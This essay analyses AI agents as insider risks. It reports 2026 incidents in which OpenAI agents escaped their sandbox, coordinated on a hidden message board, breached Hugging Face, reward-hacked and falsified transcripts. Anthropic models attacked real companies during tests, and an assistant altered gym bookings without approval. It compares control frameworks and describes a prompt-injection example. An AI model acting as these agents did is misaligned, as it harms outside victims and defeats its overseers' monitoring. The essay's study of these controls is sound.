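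Pistillo and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They say misconduct in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean models will behave the same way once deployed, but they think the ability to misbehave is reason enough to prepare. That reply is fair, but it would justify preparing for almost anything a model can be made to do. The events of 2026 provide better replies to the second and third objections.

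### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use.

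Each agent was authorised to use a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and an internal service that supplied software packages. It was not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the other agents.

The trouble began two months earlier, in training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package service on 12 May asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI says in its technical report that they left the notes using a shared password it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and a month later some had made themselves administrators of the service. On 4 July their activity overloaded it and it stopped working. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

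The next day agents set up a new message board on the same service. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack relied on flaws in the company's software and on users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet.

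Hugging Face suffered most of the known harm outside OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and they stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. By 19 July they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

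Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The agents do not seem to have wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously mapping out what it could do. OpenAI says the agents' main motive was to cheat by looking up solutions. METR gives a slightly different explanation. Many agents had already worked out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they searched Hugging Face largely for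 clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

### The controls that failed at OpenAI

The agents' isolation depended on a package service that they all shared and that was connected to the internet. Once they could misuse the service, they had a route to each other and to the internet.

OpenAI had also switched off or never installed several other safeguards. It tests models without the filters that customers' versions have, to measure their full abilities. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's software for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests.

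OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overestimate what the older system would have done, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

People had several chances to intervene even without that software:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
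- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and discovered the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the package service. The leaders handling that incident did not realise how important the message board was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The National Research Council complained in 1991 that organisations notice odd behaviour but nobody inquires. In the most instructive case, the June alert, someone at OpenAI investigated and found the right explanation two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, but the test continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30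 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems.

METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were all small experiments, and METR saw no sign that an agent had managed to erase a record afterwards. The agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people, but a technique for falsifying records would work against either. They were working towards the ability that Anderson described in his hardest case, an insider who could suppress the records of his own actions.

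### What is known about the cause

OpenAI blames four tendencies of the models: getting credit for tasks without doing them as intended (reward hacking), persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

The evidence about impossible tasks is fairly strong. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work in teams.

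These explanations come from looking back through the records. They show that the habits and the training occurred together, but not that different training would have prevented the attack. METR's investigators did not examine the training because it was outside their agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes address it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

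METR's review had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models free of charge for the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. Even so, the review gives outsiders much more information than OpenAI's account alone, and it corrects that account on motive.

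One agent hesitated before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, reasoning that its task did not cover real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so the second agent's approval was probably not an independent check.

Some of the copies read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to help. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that were active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% soon joined it. The few that refused could not stop the rest, and no person was reading their objections.

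OpenAI now plans to reward models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken. This resembles the part of a human insider programme that offers struggling employees help. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how well the approach works. The company could easily test it by giving agents tasks known to be impossible and counting how many stop.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

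OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

Each model had been told to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were also told that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they were given no limits on where to look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

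| Model | Who was harmed | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that lost credentials and had several hundred rows of its data exposed | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Owners of 15 systems that ran its malicious software, including a security company whose credentials it took | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was in a simulation |
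| An internal research model | A company whose public application it broke into | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The isolation of the test machines was the main control that failed. Neither company had checked it properly or monitored the runs as they happened. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

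Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. This seems right about how the models reached real companies, since they used a connection that humans had left open. It is less convincing about Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. In two of them, it reasoned that a real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic itself says that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

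The model that stopped was the newest of the three, which Anthropic sees as some reason for optimism. It also warns that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different targets and found different evidence, so Opus 4.7 might have stopped in the third scenario, and the newer model might have continued in the first. The account is Anthropic's own reading of the transcripts, and the company was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published it.

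### Replies to the objections

These incidents weaken the objection that a model may behave badly only because it recognises a test. The objection assumes that models can tell tests from reality and will behave better in reality. Anthropic's models instead mistook real systems for a test. Mythos 5 even treated the machines' correct date, in 2026, as evidence that somebody had staged the scene. Its belief that it was in an exercise did not protect the people whose systems ran its software.

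The mistake also creates a problem for developers, because making tests more realistic gives a model more reason to treat a real system as a possible test.

OpenAI's impossible tasks are relevant to the objection about forced choices because nobody designed them as a trap. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, because it is hard to know in advance which weaknesses are usable. Real work also contains dead ends, such as a file that no longer exists. But a dead end is not quite a forced choice, since OpenAI's agents could have reported failure and stopped. Some agents refused to join the attack, which shows that the models were capable of declining.

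The incidents are weaker evidence against the criticism that the blackmail scenario is contrived, because the models in both companies' tests had been told to attack something. An office assistant has been given no such instruction, and it usually runs with more safeguards.

### Incidents that reached the public through journalists

OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, in an incident that closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks. By then, OpenAI had published two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and their readers could have thought the attack was more isolated than it was.

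Misuse of access has also happened outside developers' tests. In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a customer's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allows. ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, adds that the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not undo it. The harm was tiny, but it happened during an ordinary errand. The gym's controls had let a customer's software change another customer's booking, which is a failure of least privilege whether a person or an AI is using the account.

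### Insiders to the developer, outsiders to the victim

The Hugging Face case fits Bishop and Gates's view that being an insider depends on the resource, because OpenAI's agents fell into all three of Anderson's categories within about two months. Leaving notes on the package service was misfeasance, because they were abusing something they were allowed to use. They committed internal penetration when they became the service's administrators, and external penetration when they accessed Hugging Face's production servers, which they had no authority to use.

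From Hugging Face's side, this was an attack by outsiders, so vetting its staff more carefully or removing former staff's accounts sooner would not have helped. Verizon's method would presumably count it as an outsider's breach, and the count would not show that the attacker was an insider somewhere else.

The agents were using computers and a password that OpenAI had given them, and the controls that failed were OpenAI's internal ones. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, but Hugging Face could not. A threat model for OpenAI therefore needs an entry for harm that its agents do to others. Engineers can easily miss this entry because they usually begin by listing the assets they want to protect, which don't include another company's servers. Following the US national definition of insider threat would not lead them to add it either, because that definition covers only harm to national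 security.

It is debatable whether these were insider incidents. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case as an example of insider risk and emphasises that agents can operate with legitimate credentials. That describes the first notes on the package service but not the break-in, in which the credentials belonged to strangers.

The opposite view is that OpenAI never trusted the agents. It put them in sandboxes because it did not know what they might do, and they had less authority than the most junior employee. On this view, the incident was a failure of containment, more like a virus escaping from a laboratory than an employee betraying the company.

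Both descriptions are partly right about OpenAI, because the agents were given some access and then took more without authorisation. The incident meets both of Pistillo and colleagues' conditions for insider risk, authorised access and a damaging action. Their claim that AI systems pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff is harder to accept. No company has 700 employees who would join an attack on another firm within days of reading about it on a noticeboard, and the prospect of prison could not deter any of the agents.

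Anthropic's incidents fit the label less well. The models ran on separate machines that could not reach the company's sensitive systems, and they did not harm anything belonging to Anthropic. They resemble security testers whose client hired them to break into a building but gave them the wrong address. Testers who realise the mistake and carry on are at fault, but the client made the first mistake. The assistant in the gym case is also different because it worked for a customer and so had limited authorised access to the system it altered.

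The label matters mainly because it affects which team acts. Calling an agent an insider directs attention to what access it has and who monitors it, while calling it a contained hazard directs attention to how well it is confined. OpenAI needed to address both access and confinement, since a password that granted less access would have prevented the early notes and a stronger sandbox might have prevented the rest.

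### Possible behaviour and known occurrence

An experiment can show that a model is capable of blackmail under certain conditions. Researchers choose those conditions because they expect them to be revealing, so the share of runs in which the model misbehaves does not predict how often it would do so in an office. An incident shows that misuse has happened in practice, but not how often it happens.

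The published numbers do not measure how often models misuse their access when they have the chance. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet. Far fewer models might have come across a real company and had the chance to attack it, and the behaviour would then be much more common among those models. Customers' models also run with safeguards that these ones lacked.

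The 700 agents at OpenAI are also a poor measure of how often such incidents occur. They all read the same board and influenced one another, so they count as one event with many participants. METR's remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, though METR mentions that other companies' agents have reportedly set up improvised message boards too.

The number of known incidents also depends on whether anyone looks for them and makes them public. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found incidents that were up to three months old. The German wiki case became public through a news report, not through OpenAI. Other developers may have had fewer incidents or searched less.

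*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the worst AI insiders are agents that behave correctly under evaluation and go wrong only in use. It calls such an agent an "agentic insider threat" and concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect one. This conclusion follows from the definition and is not evidence that such agents exist. In the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the misconduct took place during evaluations, and the problem was that nobody noticed it or stopped it in time.

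The models also seem to have had different motives in the real incidents than in the blackmail experiment, where the model acted against the person who was about to replace it. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing a goal of their own in the real incidents, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Some of those agents did risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which a simple desire for a high score would not explain. The published accounts of real incidents describe agents that used forbidden means to pursue an assigned task, but none describes an agent attacking a company to avoid being shut down. So far, agents have turned on an employer to save themselves only in experiments.

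## Frameworks that treat AI systems as insiders

Companies have long had procedures for hiring, supervising and dismissing people, and several authors now want to apply some of these procedures to AI agents. They disagree about what an agent has in common with an employee, and therefore about which procedures will work for agents.

### Trust and personnel security

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) borrows from personnel security, the work of checking and supervising people who have access to something valuable. Paul Martin used to head the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and replace "person" with "entity" to include AI systems. An organisation trusts an entity when it gives that entity access to things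 the organisation values. Insider risk is the security risk that comes from trusting people or AI systems.

Martin and Mercer judge whether an entity deserves trust by four qualities: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. The example company could measure its coding agent's competence by how often the agent's code works, and its consistency by repeating the same task. Integrity is harder to measure, but the company could check whether the agent reports its failed tests. They concede that "benign intentions" is less clear-cut for an AI system. They also warn that people may trust a model too much because it is nearly always right. An engineer who has approved 500 good changes from the agent will probably read the next one less carefully.

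Most known human insider threats became threats after they joined the organization. An AI system may already have a harmful tendency from training when it is deployed, or it may change later because of new data, outside interference, or well-meaning developers who keep editing its instructions. Its access can also grow. Martin and Mercer imagine an agent persuading a manager that it needs wider permissions to do its job, much as employees accumulate access rights when they change roles.

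Their model of personnel security has three parts. Pre-trust measures come before the organisation gives access, in-trust measures apply while the insider has it, and foundations such as governance and culture support both. Many of the measures for staff have a rough AI counterpart:

| Measure for staff | AI counterpart | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| CV | A model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results | The developer writes it |
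| Criminal-record check | A public register of misconduct by AI systems | Still only a suggestion |
| Nationality and known associates | Where the developer built the model, and on what data | Only a loose analogy |
| Psychological assessment | Tests for traits such as a tendency to flatter users | Researchers do not agree on how to read the results |
| Monitoring, and reports from colleagues | Activity logs, and review by another company's model | The reviewing model may make the same mistakes |

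The model has no separate stage for the end of employment, although many human saboteurs act after they have left. When the example company retires an agent, it has to cancel the agent's accounts and passwords, and the old model's weights will still be on a disk somewhere. Martin and Mercer point out that a system already in use may get less scrutiny when its developer updates it, so a substantially different model could inherit all of its predecessor's permissions.

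*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier RUSI commentary by the same pair, says that AI insiders "will be harder to find than their human counterparts". The later paper says only that they might be. The weaker claim is easier to defend because a company can record everything an agent does and repeat a test on it thousands of times.

Martin and Mercer borrow from personnel security, a discipline they call immature, and say that many of its practices have little basis in evidence. A company that applies those practices to AI agents therefore cannot assume that they work well even on people.

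### Authorised access and the word "person"

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, define insider risk without reference to trust. Their definition requires only authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not anyone intends the damage. The access is easy to demonstrate, since AI models now run on classified American military networks and the military's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Their evidence that AI models can do harm comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

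Pistillo and colleagues then examine whether official insider programmes cover such models. Most American definitions refer to people. They cite section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction, which refer to "a person", and the manual for defence contractors, which refers to "personnel". An official who follows these texts might investigate an analyst who reads unusual files but have no instruction to investigate an AI agent that does the same.

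Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap may make the risk from AI models higher than the risk from staff. The wording alone cannot support that conclusion, because other rules, including NIST's access controls, also apply to software on government networks. An agent outside the insider programme may still have narrow permissions and a full log of its actions. The more likely problem is that nobody will put the evidence together. An insider team can combine an employee's computer records with her badge records and her manager's concerns, but an agent's records may stay with whichever department runs it.

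The memorandum recommends three measures:

1. Test each model adversarially in the circumstances of its actual job.
2. Monitor it continuously, and block harmful actions promptly.
3. Add controls that prevent harm even if a misaligned model gets past the first two.

It also recommends that the government define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, so that officials can withdraw its permissions and review the case. The third measure is probably the most valuable because it does not require knowing whether the model is misaligned.

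### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, organise their template for risk reports as a grid. The rows are misbehaviour by AI models and misconduct by human insiders. The columns are means (the ability to do the harm, including covertly), motive (the inclination to do it) and opportunity (the chance to do it undetected, given the safeguards), which they credit to forthcoming work by METR. They say harm requires all three, so a developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is absent, but they advise developers to give evidence on each.

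The grid below describes the example company's coding agent and the engineer who supervises it. All the details are invented.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Can write a script that copies the weights; most of its reasoning is readable | Ignored every planted temptation; twice altered a test so that its own code would pass | Runs commands on the cluster that stores the weights; a third of its code goes live with no human review |
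| Engineer | Programming skill, plus the agent, plus a version of the model without safety filters | Clean background check; angry about a missed promotion | May read the weights; approves the agent's changes and can widen its permissions |

The two rows show that the insiders depend on each other. The agent adds to the engineer's means, and her reviews limit the agent's opportunity. If the company replaces the agent with a more capable model, the means in both rows increase. The engineer is also the main check on the agent, and the grid lists nobody who checks her.

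The grid has no cell for threats that involve both the engineer and the agent. The engineer could tell the agent to make a harmful change, and the log might record only the agent's account. The agent could also mislead her into approving one. Delaney and colleagues recognise that internal models make a malicious employee more dangerous, and they ask for tests of how much a model helps her. But their template calls for separate arguments about the employee and the model.

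The report also deliberately excludes several kinds of harm, including honest failures such as faulty code from a model given a task beyond its ability. It considers outsiders only when they work with an insider, and employees only as far as the harm involves internal AI models. Neither Linwei Ding's files on Google's chips nor the recorder in OpenAI's conference room would therefore fall within its scope.

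Of the three kinds of argument, Delaney and colleagues expect "the model is not able to do this" to fail first, as models improve. "It would not get the chance" holds only while the company keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. In the long run, they think, the company will have to rely mainly on "it would not want to". That is awkward because motive is the hardest of the three to measure, and they acknowledge that models sometimes fake good behaviour.

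Developers can study an agent's motives in ways that employers can't study their staff's. They can give it a thousand apparently unwatched chances to misbehave and examine its internal activity for signs of deception. They can also deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether their monitoring catches it.

Evidence on all three factors gives less protection than it seems to if it all depends on the same tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's conclusion about each factor has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the tests, hides its abilities and behaves well in all of them. The chance that all three conclusions are wrong is then at least 5%, or 50 times higher. Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as a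 human team's attack on the controls, would reduce this shared risk.

### Controls outside the model

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control. He mostly proposes extending ordinary IT practice to models. Companies would establish each model's identity, limit its privileges and log its activity, as they already do with users.

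Above all, he requires that the controls sit outside the model. In the example company, the agent would have its own account, and a separate service would decide which folders that account may open. The records would go to a store the agent cannot alter, and an authorised person could stop the agent mid-task. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to open the weights folder would not meet this requirement, because it works only if the agent obeys.

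Nadella also wants companies to use several different models, so that none of them verifies its own work. He warns that this can still leave one opaque model monitoring another, so he also calls for continuous testing of the whole system, independent audits and prompt disclosure of failures.

A control also has to be one that the agents can't tamper with, since OpenAI's agents took over the package service that their isolation depended on. An emergency stop works only if someone is willing to use it.

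Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice. It supplies AI models and infrastructure to corporate customers (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, calls its position in business software dominant and argues that unpredictable models have slowed adoption. If customers trust the model as little as possible and spend more on the systems around it, a company that sells those systems stands to gain.

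The advice may still be right, and most of it matches what NIST and RAND recommend for human insiders. But Nadella gives no test results or costs. He also says little about who should check the people running the controls, which matters to a customer whose controls Microsoft would run.

### Agents that obey an outsider's text

An outsider can take over an agent without stealing a password. In prompt injection, the outsider puts instructions into text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview.

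The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the CV as a single stream of text and predicts the text that follows. It has no built-in boundary between commands and material to read. A similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, let attackers run commands by typing them into web forms. Programmers can prevent it by making the database treat whatever a user types as data. David C doubts that a comparable fix will ever exist for language models, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

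The phrase comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, which appeared in 1988. Norm Hardy described a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its programs, a compiler, translated customers' code into a form the machine could run:

1. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, so that it could keep statistics there.
2. A customer could name a file in which the compiler should put debugging information.
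3. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same system folder.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler was allowed to write in that folder, and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting for both the company and the customer and had no way to keep their authority separate.

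His remedy was a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems that use lists of permissions.

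Suppose the example company's coding agent reads bug reports from the public and can send files out of the cluster. An outsider submits a report that includes, among technical details, an instruction for the agent to send the weights folder to a certain address for diagnosis. If the agent complies, it uses the company's authority to carry out a stranger's request.

The agent is then a compromised insider. Unlike the case of the contractor whose password somebody stole, this one involves no second login or unfamiliar computer. Better login security would not help, and looking for extra sessions, as James Anderson advised, would find nothing. But attackers usually need several attempts, so David C recommends looking for an agent's failed attempts to use its tools.

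Capabilities would help by restricting the agent to the files it needs for its current task. If it is fixing the company's website, an injected instruction cannot make it access the weights. But if the task requires the weights, the agent holds that capability, and the outsider's text can still influence how the agent uses it. Nobody can yet reliably specify inside a language model which authority goes with which file, as a programmer can in a compiler.

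David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Whenever the coding agent read a public bug report, it would lose access to the weights and the ability to send files out. The company could have one agent read the reports and another change the code, but a free-text summary passed between them might carry the injected instruction. A form with fixed choices for details such as which page is broken would be safer.

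Coding agents constantly read text written by outsiders, including documentation and other people's software, so applying the rule strictly would leave many of them with too little access to be useful. David C accepts that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do that job without a language model.

### Whether insider risk requires intent

The frameworks differ in how they treat intent. Neither Nadella nor Pistillo and colleagues require it. Martin and Mercer treat it as a matter of degree, from unwitting to deliberate, while Delaney and colleagues make motive one of three necessary conditions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy rather than to human intent.

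It is also unclear what intent means for a language model. Martin and Mercer suggest that it might lie in the model's design or instructions, or emerge independently of both. They doubt that current models can deceive in the human sense. A company can protect itself without settling this question. It can check whether an agent repeats a harmful action after a clear instruction to stop, hides the action, and misbehaves more when it seems to be unobserved. An agent that does all three is dangerous in much the same way as a person who means harm.

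An agent's access and the harm it could cause are enough to decide what it should be allowed to do, because limits such as a cap on outgoing data work regardless of the agent's reasons for acting.

After an incident, the company needs to know why the agent acted as it did. If the agent misunderstood its task, clearer instructions may be enough. If it obeyed an injected instruction, the company should find the text and check what else has read it. If the model is misaligned, the company may have to withdraw every copy, including those that have done nothing wrong, and review their past work. A company that mistakes misalignment for a misunderstanding might rewrite the instructions and leave the model in place.

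Views about intent also affect where investigators look. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous human insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* instead points to people who have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, and compares misaligned agents to them. Neither work supports its ranking with case counts. Investigators might find an insider's contacts with a foreign handler, but they would have no such contacts to find if the insider believed he was doing his job.

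Ignoring intent altogether would also make insider risk too broad to manage. Every faulty script that deleted a file would count as an insider incident, and the insider team would spend most of its time on software bugs.

### Where the comparison with staff fails

The comparison between AI systems and insiders works best for access limits, logs and divided authority, because these controls do not depend on what the insider thinks. Some of them are easier to apply to an agent than to a person. An agent's permissions can expire after every task without offending it. Monitoring can make employees resentful, but there is no evidence that it has this effect on agents. The logs may still contain private messages from the people who work with the agent.

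Deterrence is much weaker against an AI agent than against a human insider, because the agent has no job or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer instead aim deterrence at outsiders, who might give up on planting or manipulating an AI system if they expected the company to catch and expose them. They add that nobody has settled who is accountable when an AI system does harm.

Background checks are useful because a person's past conduct helps predict their future conduct, and few people can fake a whole career. A new model has no work history to check. The company can test it far more thoroughly than any job applicant, but a model that recognises the tests could pass them all.

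Martin and Mercer suggest that a prompt telling a model it is a happy and loyal employee might make it more trustworthy, but they report no results. An employee's loyalty usually grows out of years of pay, friendships and shared work. A sentence in a prompt has no such basis, and an outsider may be able to override it with another sentence.

Colleagues are a valuable control on human insiders because they notice things that nobody asked them to look for. As a partial substitute, Martin and Mercer recommend that models from different vendors check each other's work. A way for agents to alert a human, like the confidential reporting channels that companies provide for staff, is also worth trying, because it would take little effort and nobody was reading the objections that some of OpenAI's agents raised.

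The largest difference between human and AI insiders is that one model can run as thousands of copies. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being a malicious insider. It should expect about five, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Now suppose it runs 1,000 identical copies of a model that has a 0.5% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned workers is still five, but the company has a 99.5% chance of having none and a 0.5% chance of having 1,000.

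An insider programme that can find and remove five people a year would suit the first company but not the second. At the second, investigators would usually find nothing, but in the worst case they would be investigating the entire workforce. Real copies do not behave exactly alike, so a company staffed by them would fall somewhere between the two.

Copies also produce more work than people can check. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that agents combine "the hard parts of both" insiders and outsiders, because they have an insider's broad access and can act at a scale that may overwhelm labour-intensive security measures. If 1,000 copies each do 100 tasks a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags one task in 1,000, analysts will receive about 100 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, these take about 33 hours to investigate, or a full day's work for four people. The paper adds that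 an attacker who compromises one agent may be able to spread that influence to others.

AI systems are also harder to dismiss than employees. A company that suspends a model loses every AI worker that runs on it, rather than the one worker it would lose by suspending an engineer, so managers have a strong reason to decide that a warning sign is a false alarm. Keeping a second vendor's model ready would make it easier to suspend the first, which also supports Nadella's advice to use several models.

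### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Context: starting access | Control: what checks the insider | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Mercer | Access that an organisation gives out of trust, plus any the insider gains later | Checks before access, monitoring during it, governance throughout | Anything a human insider might do, from fraud to espionage | A scale from unwitting to deliberate |
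| Pistillo and colleagues | Authorised access to government systems, information or staff | Job-specific tests, continuous monitoring, further controls in case those fail | Damage to national security | Not required |
| Delaney and colleagues | Internal models, and staff with privileged access to them | Access limits and monitoring, with evidence that they withstand attack | Sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse, theft of weights | Required, as motive |
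| Nadella | Any model with access to a company's data or systems | Permissions, records and a way to stop the model, all outside it | Harmful actions by models on a company's behalf | Not required |

None of the four works reports a trial of its whole framework, though developers already use some of the parts. Delaney and colleagues say that many of their recommendations on AI misbehaviour reflect assessments published by Anthropic and other leading developers. Anthropic, for example, has trained deliberately misaligned models to test whether its monitoring would detect them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on human insiders go further beyond current practice than those on AI misbehaviour.

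Nadella's controls have the longest track record, because companies have used accounts, permissions and logs for decades. But they have mostly been used on people and ordinary software, which don't search for flaws in the controls as persistently as OpenAI's agents did. Martin and Mercer describe the evidence on insider risk as flimsy for both people and AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a programme that the US government has not yet built.

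A developer could add a deliberately misaligned agent to the kind of theft test that RAND recommends, using fake weights in a copy of the training pipeline. The developer could then count how often the human testers and the agent each got the weights out alone, and how often they succeeded together.
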